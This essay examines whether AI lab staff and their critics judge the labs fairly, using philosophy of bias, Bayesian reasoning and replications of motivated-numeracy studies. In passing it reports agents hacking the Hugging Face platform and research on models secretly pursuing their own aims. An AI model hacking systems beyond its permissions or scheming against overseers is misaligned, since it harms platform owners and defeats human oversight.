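Four months into the job, Carlsmith still held in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that a wiser civilisation would probably delay superintelligence for years while learning to build it safely. He thought governments could reasonably demand safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and forbid companies to proceed until a neutral third party had certified those cases. He wrote that this would be "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do".

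Carlsmith also questioned whether racing is inevitable, using an example of two countries. Suppose a country estimates a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If it expects its rival to rush, it has reason to rush too. But if the chance falls to 10 per cent when both go slowly, a country whose rival is going slowly would add 40 percentage points of risk by rushing, and might well prefer to wait. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other, so a country that assumes the worst can help cause the race it fears. Carlsmith added that the hope of avoiding a race fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger and will rush regardless.

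The same reasoning could apply to labs. It supports Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI, and one would not expect it from an employee who had come to feel a need to justify racing.

Other parts of the essay suit a lab better. Carlsmith warns that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage, and he disagrees with campaigners who would abandon nearly all technical safety research to work on slowing AI down. But he had already discussed the concentration of power and defended technical research in the November post, so his months at Anthropic can't explain why he holds those views.

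He has also kept publishing on other subjects, including the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) and a talk at Yale Law School on documents like the one he helped write for Claude. His agreement with Anthropic evidently still lets him write. But four months is a short time, and the March essay is about how companies and countries could slow down. An employee could grow much fonder of Anthropic without changing his views on that.

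### Staff at other labs

Employees of OpenAI and Google have been similarly frank about danger. In personal comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with development, and Laura Weidinger of Google warned against "a mindless race". A reader of Carlsmith's post pointed out that several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic went further and signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Carlsmith had not signed, because he wanted to think more about the condition on public support. A ban would stop these employees' own companies from building superintelligence. But someone can want a ban that applies to every company and still think that, without one,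 the world is better off with their own lab in the race.

Leo Gao's list of ways labs distort judgement is closer to what Carlsmith did, but Gao singled out Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

Joe Benton judged Anthropic's conduct in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), two weeks after leaving. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He also wrote that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The same remark from someone still on the team would have been stronger evidence that staff can judge their employer well.

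Some people outside the labs also believe that safety staff should stay. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that employees who take alignment seriously are obliged to quit. He argues that if nobody can stop the race, much depends on whether the leading companies have good alignment teams and will use whatever lead they have for safety research. Alexander may be wrong, but he can't believe this out of a wish to justify a job at a lab, because he doesn't have one.

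## The case that critics have the same stakes and motives settle little

Scott Alexander has no lab job to justify, but people outside the labs also have friends, missions and past choices. Omar, another invented person, got an offer from Ruth's lab the same month she did, but he turned it down and joined a small group that campaigns against the labs. His colleagues there are now his closest friends, and he thinks of himself as someone who gave up a large salary to resist a dangerous industry. If Ruth's lab is making the world safer, he gave up the money for nothing and has spent three years obstructing people who were helping.

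A listener who ignores Ruth's praise because of her stakes would also have to ignore Omar's criticism because of his, and would then learn nothing about the lab from either of them.

### Distortions outside the labs

Almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a frontier lab, according to Transformer. Researchers and their funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities. Transformer also quotes a paper that raises concerns about research on "scheming", in which an AI model secretly pursues its own aims. The paper says that people who fear AI may read too much into signs of scheming, and that most of the papers reporting it come from a close-knit group who already thought very powerful AI was near.

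Friendships and relationships between critics and lab staff complicate the comparison. For example, a critic whose partner works at Anthropic has a personal reason to criticize the company less harshly.

Leo Gao, who listed ways labs distort their researchers' judgement, thinks LessWrong also distorts judgement, in roughly the opposite direction. LessWrong is an online forum where many alignment researchers and critics of the labs publish and argue. Gao doubts that an environment with little distortion is easy to find, and recommends spending time in both places and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

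Another participant in the discussion distrusted this kind of reasoning and had often seen prominent people at Anthropic use it. People can easily see themselves as the sensible middle if they don't decide beforehand what the extremes are, or if they judge the range of opinion by the people they happen to meet.

A view is not more likely to be right because it falls between two others. If lab staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and critics put it at 70, someone who picks the midpoint, 40, has no more evidence than either group. If the staff then became more complacent and said 2 per cent, the midpoint would fall to 36, even though nothing about AI had changed.

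Gao replied that the aim was not to be in the centre of everything. For example, Gao said, nobody should divide their time between the far left and the far right. Gao considers LessWrong much closer to sane than the labs, so despite pointing out distortions on both sides, Gao does not think they are equally large. The other participant agreed that the labs' distortions are probably much greater, and guessed that a capable person with no prior commitments would conclude the same after a long investigation. But such an investigation would be hard. Without one, lab staff can make nearly the same complaint about LessWrong, and everyone relies on what they already believed.

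### Lewis on explaining an error before finding it

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining what led them to the mistake. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In the story, which Worldview Bulletin quotes, five-year-old Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel concludes that nobody needs to refute anything to win an argument.

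Futility Closet (2023) reproduces a passage in which Lewis says you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He compares testing a belief to checking a sum, which you can only do by working through it. Guessing what total the other person hoped for doesn't help.

If Ruth argues that her lab's published safety methods have made other companies more careful, Omar can check what those companies did. Her lunches with colleagues don't affect whether she is right. Equally, the fact that Omar once turned down a job at the lab doesn't answer his case against it. Lewis also noticed that people explain views by their causes selectively. In a later passage, which a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he writes that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes.

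But anyone can check a sum. When Ruth says that a confidential test found nothing dangerous, Omar cannot repeat the test, so he has to decide whether to believe her, and her honesty and judgement become part of the evidence. Lewis's rule therefore works well for arguments but much less well for testimony.

### Ballantyne on when to call an opponent biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks when people may discount an opponent's testimony because the opponent is biased. He argues that they shouldn't infer bias just from their own belief that the opponent is wrong, because this would allow anyone to dismiss any opponent, including people who know far more. Omar makes this inference when he is sure that the lab does harm and concludes that only bias can explain why Ruth, who is as clever and well informed as he is, gets it wrong.

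A better method is to identify something that tends to bias people and check whether it applies to the opponent. In an example Ballantyne takes from another philosopher, David Christensen, you are at a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents are rarely impartial about their children.

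Ballantyne then supposes that the father is a professional contest judge whose training helps him avoid favouring his own students. The fact that he is Aksel's father may then no longer be enough to discount him. So before calling someone biased, people should also look for anything that might counteract the bias, which Ballantyne doubts they usually do.

For Omar, this means looking at how Ruth handles evidence and at any precautions she has taken, such as publishing a record, as Joe Carlsmith did before joining Anthropic. If friendship with colleagues is a reason to discount Ruth's views, it is also a reason to discount his own, and the method will, as Ballantyne puts it, "explode in our hands".

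Omar may reply that he has examined his own thinking and found no bias. Psychologists have found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. According to the research Ballantyne reviews, people judge others by their behavior but rely on introspection to judge themselves, and introspection doesn't reveal most biases. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave observers detailed reports of other people's thoughts. The observers believed the reports but still thought those people were more biased than themselves.

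Ballantyne compares this to a pilot short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations feel sound to her whether or not they are, so rechecking them doesn't help, and she needs an oxygen detector. In an experiment about a century ago, two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Onlookers let air back in when they saw that the two had turned blue and could hardly stand, and one of the scientists wrote an indignant note about the "bastard" who had turned the tap.

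Ballantyne still thinks that people can reasonably discount Aksel's father, or climate researchers paid by the oil industry. In harder disputes, he concludes that people should often hold their controversial views less confidently. On his view, Ruth and Omar should both become less sure about the lab, but they would be no closer to knowing which of them was right. His argument also doesn't show that they are equally biased.

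### Vavova on beliefs that depend on a past choice

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements that are true because of their meaning alone and statements whose truth also depends on the world. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might do so only because he had gone to Oxford.

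Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that such a discovery sometimes, but not always, gives people reason to doubt a belief. In one of her examples, you watch a short video and then read data suggesting that pets help chronically ill elderly patients, which you find convincing. The experimenters then tell you that for half the participants they hid messages in the video to make the data look convincing, and that they can't disclose which half you were in. Rereading the data won't reassure you, because it would look convincing either way, so you should become less confident. Contrary to Lewis's rule, learning about the cause of a belief matters here before anyone has shown that the belief is wrong.

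Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means setting aside the belief and their arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must lower their confidence unless they can independently show that they are reliable. That rule would lead to general scepticism, since nobody can independently rule out being a brain in a vat. So Ruth needs to revise her belief only if she has some evidence that her friends have probably led her astray, not just because they might have influenced her.

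Cohen had such evidence. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, but their graduates disagreed, so one group had to be wrong. If he had known that Harvard's professors were charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could have suspected Harvard's students of following their teachers, and worried less about his own view.

Ruth and Omar's disagreement resembles the one between Cohen and a Harvard graduate, but it differs in two ways. Cohen chose Oxford more or less on a whim, whereas Ruth joined her lab partly because she already approved of it, and Omar turned it down because he didn't. Their disagreement today may simply continue the one they had three years ago. Also, Oxford and Harvard students had access to the same arguments, whereas Ruth has seen things at the lab that Omar hasn't.

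A lottery would give better evidence of influence. Suppose 200 undecided researchers drew lots, with half going to labs and half to campaign groups. If they read the same reports for a year and most came to agree with their new colleagues, both groups would be in much the same position as Cohen. Labs do not hire by lottery, so people usually have to guess how much of an employee's opinion came from the job.

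Vavova also says that there is no general rule for how far to revise a belief, or in which direction, because that depends on how the influence worked. Someone who knows only that something has distorted her judgement may be unable to correct it.

### Kelly on why opponents look biased

In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) argues that people are often rationally required to think that those who disagree with them are biased, even if they know nothing about why the others believe what they do. This follows from his view that bias involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness (explained in a review in Public Discourse, 2023).

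Omar thinks ten decisions the lab made last year were all reckless, and Ruth defends all ten. Whichever of them is right, the other has made ten mistakes in the same direction, in the lab's favour if Ruth is wrong and against it if Omar is. Each therefore sees a systematic error in the other, without knowing anything about the other's friends or career. When Omar calls Ruth biased, he may be adding nothing to his claim that she was wrong ten times. Kishore (2024), in a review of *Bias*, reports that Kelly thinks this also explains the bias blind spot better than psychologists' usual account.

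A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that systematic mistakes need not come from bias. A basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and wrongly calls the same foul against both teams is incompetent but doesn't favour either. People who once believed the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. Ruth might likewise be wrong about all ten decisions because her managers pass on mostly good news.

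Kelly would still allow that Ruth might be biased in that case, because he argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that a social environment can make people biased even if their own thinking works perfectly. Whether to call her biased matters less than the remedy, since an employee who reasons well from one-sided information needs better information, while one who excuses whatever her friends do needs someone to check her reasoning.

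Two people can accuse each other of bias with equal confidence when only one is biased. Kelly thinks the unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to keep believing what they do. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts this, and imagines a man called Truenorth who can always point north blindfolded but has no evidence that he can. The reviewer argues that Truenorth has no more reason to believe himself than someone who guesses. Either way, a listener who hears only the two accusations can't tell which person is unbiased.

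A person's stake in an issue can also be used either to support or to discredit their view. Ruth can say that working at the lab gives her special insight, and Omar can say that it compromises her. If someone accused Omar's campaign group of exaggerating, Omar could claim special insight and Ruth could call him compromised. Alexander made this point about bias arguments in general in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote that people tend to trust those with the most at stake when they are allies and distrust them when they are opponents.

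People can also make too much of the fact that everyone is biased, as Persuasion's *The "Everyone Is Biased" Bias* warns. It doesn't mean that everyone is equally biased or that everyone's word deserves the same weight. A jury can reasonably trust an alibi from a passing stranger more than one from the defendant's mother, even though she may be telling the truth.

### How much an endorsement is worth

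Suppose that an employee chosen at random would endorse the lab with probability 0.9 if it is good for the world, and with probability 0.6 if it is not. These numbers are invented, as are the other inputs below. An endorsement is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, times as probable if the lab is good as if it isn't. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and a listener uses it to update the odds that the lab is good:

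new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A listener who starts out 50 per cent confident that the lab is good has odds of 1 to 1. An endorsement raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If the employee declines to endorse the lab, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and the listener's confidence falls to 20 per cent. The refusal has a larger effect because it is much less common at a good lab than at a bad one.

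The 0.6 covers biased belief, hidden doubts and selective hiring, so the listener doesn't need to know which of them explains Ruth's endorsement. Stronger pressure to approve raises the figure, and if it reached 0.9, her endorsement would be worth nothing as evidence, which is what a critic tries to establish with a debunking argument.

Even then, her endorsement would be evidence that the lab does harm only if employees were more likely to endorse a harmful lab than a good one. Omar can reasonably say that her praise should reassure nobody, but he can't count it against the lab.

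The same reasoning applies to a remark in the discussion of Gao's list that people's unawareness of distortion at the labs is exactly what one would expect if the distortion existed. That may be true, but people would also be unaware of it if it didn't exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

If Omar has the same bias in the other direction, he condemns the lab with probability 0.9 when it does harm and 0.6 when it does good. His condemnation lowers a listener's confidence that the lab does good from 50 per cent to 40, while his refusal to condemn it would raise that confidence to 80. If Ruth endorses the lab and Omar condemns it, and neither has influenced the other, the listener's confidence returns to 50 per cent.

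The two cancel out only because their biases are equally strong. If Omar would condemn a good lab with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, his condemnation would be three times as probable if the lab did harm as if it were good. After hearing both of them, the listener would put the chance that the lab is good at 33 per cent. So even if a lab employee is right that critics have motives too, the criticism may still be stronger evidence than the praise.

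Critics' statements, like employees', carry more weight when their friends would rather not hear them. Transformer's article about the AI safety community's insularity is a mild example, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the main funder of both Transformer and that community.

These calculations apply to people the listener chooses at random, not to dissenters who come forward. In a company of 5,000 with the same invented probabilities, about 500 employees would decline to endorse it even if it were good for the world, and about 2,000 if it were not. Both figures are so large that a listener learns little from the existence of three public dissenters. The reasons Jacob Coxon, Shaya Zarkesh and Joe Benton gave when they left deserve much more attention than their number.

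### Why a hundred colleagues may count as two people

Colleagues read the same memos, hear the same talks and discuss them, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. A hundred endorsements from one workplace are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred from people who formed their opinions separately.

To see how much less, suppose that *n* people each give the lab a score, and that each person's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel out, and the average score has an error with variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance is larger:

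σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

A smaller number of independent people, *m*, would produce an equally accurate average, with variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of opinions:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 100 colleagues with *r* = 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. Asking 1,000 hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is two. As a rough guide, two independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a listener's confidence from 50 to 69 per cent. A hundred such endorsements would make the listener almost certain.

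Agreement alone does not show that people's errors are highly correlated. If a hundred engineers inspect a bridge separately and all find it safe, they agree completely but have little reason to share a mistake. To judge whether a hundred lab employees are more like those engineers or like a hundred readers of one memo, a listener would have to ask what each employee has seen firsthand.

The same formula applies to critics. A hundred people who read the same forum, share friends and rely on the same few leaked documents may also count as about two independent opinions. Ten people from different professions and countries, with *r* = 0.1, would count as more than five.

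Averaging the opinions of staff and critics fully cancels their opposing biases only if those biases are equally large. If staff score the lab 10 points too high and critics score it 30 points too low, the average is still 10 points too low.

Public Discourse notes that Kelly thinks a whole can be unbiased even when its parts are very biased, and gives the example of a court, where lawyers argue for opposite sides. A judge relies on evidence that each side has to produce and the other can examine, rather than averaging the lawyers' opinions. But critics of a lab often have to argue without seeing the test results that its staff find reassuring.

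## Whether group identity changes beliefs or only what people say

Even if Omar could read the same confidential test results as Ruth, they might disagree about what the results show. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people often misread evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group, and that the best reasoners do it most. To test this, he and three colleagues showed Americans a small table of numbers about gun control. Many researchers have since repeated the experiment. Others have tested whether people believe what they say by paying them for correct answers.

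The answer matters for AI labs because an anonymous survey can uncover doubts that staff hide, but not biases in what they sincerely believe.

### Kahan's thesis

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that being wrong about climate change doesn't harm an ordinary citizen, because one person's opinions and habits hardly affect the climate. But if their friends treat opinions on the subject as a sign of loyalty, people who disagree could lose their friends' trust, and perhaps work as well. Each person therefore has a reason to interpret the evidence as their group does, even though everyone suffers when a whole country does so. This is how Kahan explains identity-protective cognition.

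He expects it only where people's answers to a factual question have come to signal which group they belong to, which is rare. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and on questions like that, people who understand science better also judge better.

Kahan predicts that people who are good with numbers will disagree with one another more than other people do about issues such as gun control and nuclear waste. They have the same social reasons as everyone else to reach their group's conclusion, and they are better at finding support for it in difficult evidence. A more familiar explanation of public disputes is that people understand too little science, which would imply that those who are good with numbers disagree less.

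### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan and his colleagues recruited 1,111 American adults in spring 2013 and tested their numeracy, meaning their ability to reason with numbers and their inclination to do so. Each participant then saw the results of one fictional study. In one version, researchers had given some patients a new cream for skin rashes and left others untreated:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
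|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants did not see the last column, which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not. The treated patients did worse, since 223 of 298 improved, compared with 107 of 128 untreated patients. Most people notice that 223 is much larger than 75 or 107 and conclude that the cream works.

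Another version swapped the two column headings, so the data showed that the cream worked. The other two versions used the same four numbers as counts of cities, sorted by whether they had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and whether crime had fallen or risen. In one, the ban went with less crime, which matched most liberals' views, and in the other it went with more crime, which matched most conservatives' views. In all four versions, a quick look suggested the wrong answer.

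Overall, 59 per cent of participants gave the wrong answer. Even the more numerate half were right only 48 per cent of the time on the skin cream question. The most numerate tenth were right 75 per cent of the time on that question and 57 per cent of the time on the gun ban question.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with partisans who had answered three. Among the highly numerate, people whose politics fit the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics did not. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps supports Kahan's prediction, but its margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

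The researchers think participants accepted the answer from a quick look if they liked it and checked again if they didn't, and that checking led those who were good with numbers to the right answer. Highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to read the data correctly when the data showed that the ban had reduced crime. They were only 11 points more likely to do so when the data showed an increase, and that difference could be due to chance.

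Highly numerate participants did better than less numerate ones when the correct answer suited their side, so participants were not simply choosing their side's answer without reading the table.

### What survived replication

Connor and colleagues tried the experiment on 746 people, mostly British, with a fictional study of whether stricter border controls reduce radicalisation among immigrants. People's political values affected how well they read the border table, roughly as Kahan would expect. But the more numerate participants were neither more nor less divided than the rest. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect of numeracy. They also had everyone spend ten minutes researching the subject online first, which may have changed how people approached the table.

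Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) committed to an analysis in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, so that they could not pick a favourable one later. Other researchers disagree about whether the result was mixed or a failure to find the numeracy effect.

Kahan and Ellen Peters had argued that earlier studies failed to find the effect because small or unrepresentative samples could hide it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after one of the original authors confirmed that the panel was good enough. They kept the original numbers but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

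Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited them, so the most numerate people were more accurate but no more partisan. On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, the gap was 19 points for the less numerate half and 2 points for the more numerate half, though the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

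More recently, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked British participants whether looser rules on Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for extremism. The analysis compared people who scored very high and very low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Low scorers were right 73 per cent of the time when the looser rules were linked to less support for extremism, and 57 per cent when they were linked to more. High scorers showed the opposite pattern. They were right 39 per cent of the time in the first case and 55 per cent in the second, but this difference was not statistically significant. Numeracy again made no difference to the bias.

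They also found that high scorers did much better when the skin cream worked (68 per cent) than when it made rashes worse (36 per cent). Political loyalty seems unlikely to explain that gap, which is a reason to be cautious about comparisons between such small groups.

In a second experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues added percentages to the table, and the political bias fell substantially. People seem to rely on what they already think mainly when evidence is hard to interpret, and much of the evidence about an AI lab's effect on the world is far harder to interpret than four numbers in a table.

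Theorists still build on the 2017 result. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models reasoning as a chain of thoughts guided from the start by an unspoken rule about identity. It holds that expertise can make the resulting rationalisation easier. This could explain the numeracy effect, but it adds no new evidence that the effect exists.

The replications therefore support a modest political bias but provide little evidence that it grows with ability. A critic who argues that brilliant lab employees must be especially good at fooling themselves is relying on the second, weaker claim. But lab employees also have little reason to think their ability protects them, because in the largest of these studies the gap was just as wide among the most numerate participants.

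### Different starting beliefs

Even the modest bias may not come from a motive. Stagnaro and colleagues describe an objection raised in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) that people with different politics also start with different beliefs about the facts, and that good reasoners may rely more on those beliefs. Someone who is unsure what a table shows can sensibly use what she already knows to guess.

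Suppose Ann is 80 per cent confident that a study of gun bans found less crime, and Bob is only 20 per cent confident. Both glance at the study's table and get the impression that crime rose. They know such impressions are right 60 per cent of the time, so this one is 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as likely if the study found more crime as if it found less. Ann's odds on less crime fall from 4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent. Bob's fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 6, or 14 per cent. If asked what the table shows, Ann will say that crime fell and Bob will say that it rose. They saw the same numbers and followed the same rule, so their different starting beliefs are enough to explain their different answers, even if neither prefers one answer to be true.

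The original experiment contains a hint that such expectations matter. Participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 points better at reading the table when it linked the gun ban to more crime than when it linked the ban to less. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. The effect of this shared expectation seems to have been about as large as some of the partisan gaps.

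Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their opinions on the topic beforehand, so they could partly separate the effect of prior beliefs from that of politics. People were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer matched their prior beliefs. After allowing for that, they were still 8 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so prior beliefs explained little of the original 9-point gap. However, a short questionnaire measures beliefs only roughly, so some of the 8 points could still reflect beliefs it missed.

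The economist Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids this difficulty. He asked each participant for a number, such as a crime figure, that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Then he showed them a message saying the true figure was higher or lower, and asked whether it came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. Someone who thinks "higher" and "lower" are equally likely should expect each source to send "higher" half the time, so the message is no evidence about which source sent it. Participants still trusted messages more when the messages favoured their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change. Different starting beliefs can't explain that, because each message compared the true figure with the participant's own estimate.

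So motives do seem to affect how people judge evidence, but it remains hard to show that they have biased a particular person. Suppose an outside group reports that Ruth's lab skipped a safety test, and that such a report is six times as likely if the lab skipped the test as if it didn't. Before the report, Ruth thought the chance was 5 per cent because she had seen the lab run its tests carefully. She should now think it is 24 per cent. Omar thought it was 50 per cent, and should now think it is 86 per cent. Omar thinks Ruth is dismissing a serious accusation, but both have given the report the same weight. To show that Ruth is biased, he would need evidence that she judges her lab and its rivals by different standards, or that she had no good reason for her initial estimate.

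Her reasons for the 5 per cent matter because some of her confidence came from her colleagues. If loyalty shaped what she believed about the lab last year, it can affect her conclusions this year even if she handles every new report fairly, because unbiased reasoning from a biased belief usually leads to a biased conclusion.

### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

The philosophers Glüer and Spectre object to Kahan's account of how his highly numerate participants reasoned. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), they reconstruct the process and find "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". A conservative who dislikes the first impression the table gives has a motive to keep working. But he then does the division correctly and accepts the right answer because the numbers support it. Glüer and Spectre conclude that the numeracy effect,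 even if real, does not give Kahan's thesis the support he claims.

Their point affects how an outsider should respond to Ruth, who checked the damning report on her lab but not the flattering one. Her objections to the damning report are sound, so attacking them will fail. A critic would do better to look for errors in the flattering report.

### Paying people to be accurate

None of this shows whether people believe the answers they give. In 1988, a survey asked Americans whether unemployment had improved since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, compared with about 30 per cent of strong Democrats. Some of the Democrats who didn't say so may have thought unemployment was no better. Others may have known or suspected that it had fallen but not wanted to give Reagan credit.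 Researchers call this second behaviour expressive responding, or cheerleading.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) used two national surveys about the economy to test whether group identity changes beliefs or only what people say. In 2004 they offered some participants a dollar for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered some participants two dollars and asked others only to be as accurate as they could. Both the money and the request significantly reduced the differences between Republicans' and Democrats' answers, though neither gave anyone new information about the economy.

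John Bullock and colleagues ran a similar study in the same year and also paid participants for admitting that they did not know. According to Khanna and Sood's *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (2017), incentives reduced partisan bias by as much as half in these two studies.

That does not mean half of partisans were lying, because some may have been guessing. Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it is bad because the other party is in power. If she is offered a dollar, she may think for longer and realise that this is a poor way to guess. Some of the bias that remained may also have been insincere, because a dollar may be too little to make a committed partisan praise an opponent.

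Khanna and Sood also tested the effect of payments using Kahan's gun-control table. They offered some participants an extra ten cents for the right answer, but made the offer only after the table had disappeared from the screen. The money could therefore change what people reported but not how carefully they had read the table. The first two of their three studies included 1,290 people who were good with numbers and had an opinion on the ban.

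Without the payment, people who favoured a gun ban were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited them. The payment closed this gap by raising the share who correctly reported an unwelcome result from 41 to 57 per cent. Among people who opposed a ban, the gap was 12 points without the payment and 14 with it. A third study, with a more typical sample, found the same contrast between the two groups but a smaller improvement among those who favoured a ban, from 26 to 33 per cent.

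It isn't clear why ten cents made only one side more candid. With a similar table about the minimum wage, opponents of a higher minimum showed a gap of 27 points, which the payment reduced to 16, while supporters were better at reporting results they disliked. The studies show that some apparent misreading is only misreporting, but the share varies too much by group and topic to apply a single figure to AI researchers.

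The payments also moved some of the bias into participants' judgments of the study itself. Khanna and Sood found that participants paid to report an unwelcome result correctly became more inclined to call the study unconvincing. An AI lab employee could similarly concede that an outside evaluation found a serious failure, and then decide that the evaluators had run it badly.

### Debaters assigned a side

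Another weakness of surveys of partisans is that people choose their party, just as lab employees choose their lab. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele avoided this problem in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) by studying two international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. Debaters on the two sides should therefore start with the same opinions on average.

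The researchers privately asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and rewarded accurate answers, but the debaters' answers still favoured the side they had to defend. Their attitudes shifted the same way, and they became more confident that their side had the better case. The change happened before the debate, while they were preparing to persuade others, and hearing the opposing arguments did not make the two sides' views converge.

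Random assignment rules out selection, and private answers with money at stake make cheerleading unlikely. The debate results are therefore better evidence than the gun-control table that a role can change sincere beliefs. A debater's role is also brief and involves no lasting loyalty to the position.

The experiment applies most directly to lab employees who have to make the case for their company, such as recruiters and policy staff. Ruth also did this, though unpaid, when she persuaded two former classmates to join, and the effect may have begun while she was working out what to tell them. It would apply to Omar too, who argues against the labs every working day. But the debaters were defending a side to win a contest, and the study did not test what happens to an engineer who never has to defend the company.

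### From voters to lab staff

Kahan's explanation depends on voters suffering almost no harm from their own mistakes. Lab employees' mistakes can do a lot of harm, depending on the question they are answering. Ruth's error could put a dangerous model into use if she is one of five people deciding whether it has passed a safety test. But if she is one of 5,000 employees with an opinion on whether the lab is good for the world, her error will probably change little beyond her own career.

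A rough way to put Kahan's reasoning is that going along with the group pays when

s > pv,

where s is the social cost of disagreeing, p is the chance that being right changes what happens, and v is how much the person values that change. Suppose Ruth cares 100 times as much about the lab making the right decision as about her colleagues' approval. If she has a one-in-five chance of deciding the safety test, accuracy is worth 20 times as much to her as approval. If she has a one-in-5,000 chance of affecting the lab's overall course, it is worth only a fiftieth as much. On these invented numbers, she has good reason to be honest with herself about the test and little reason to be honest with herself about the lab.

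Someone who believes that humanity's survival is at stake might value the right decision millions of times as much as approval, but people's minds probably don't weigh the two so neatly. If they did, such a person would put accuracy first on both questions, and employees with the strongest sense of mission would be the least biased. Shaya Zarkesh instead found that his wish to do good made it harder to consider that Anthropic might be doing harm.

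The questions that divide lab staff from critics also differ in how strongly people treat the answers as signs of loyalty. Ruth's colleagues probably won't doubt her commitment if she says that an interpretability method doesn't work. She can also say that AI may kill everyone, since many of them agree. Saying that a rival would handle the technology better, or that the company should stop, is more likely to mark her as an outsider. If Kahan is right about when identity matters, Ruth's judgement should be least reliable on those two questions.

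Kahan has also considered whether scientists differ from the public. Scientific training develops critical reasoning, but people can use that to protect an identity as well as to find the truth. Science has safeguards against this, such as peer review, replication and rivals who want to prove each other wrong. Scientists appear most vulnerable to this bias when a finding threatens the standing of their own research group. The bias is then hard to detect because it looks like ordinary scientific scepticism.

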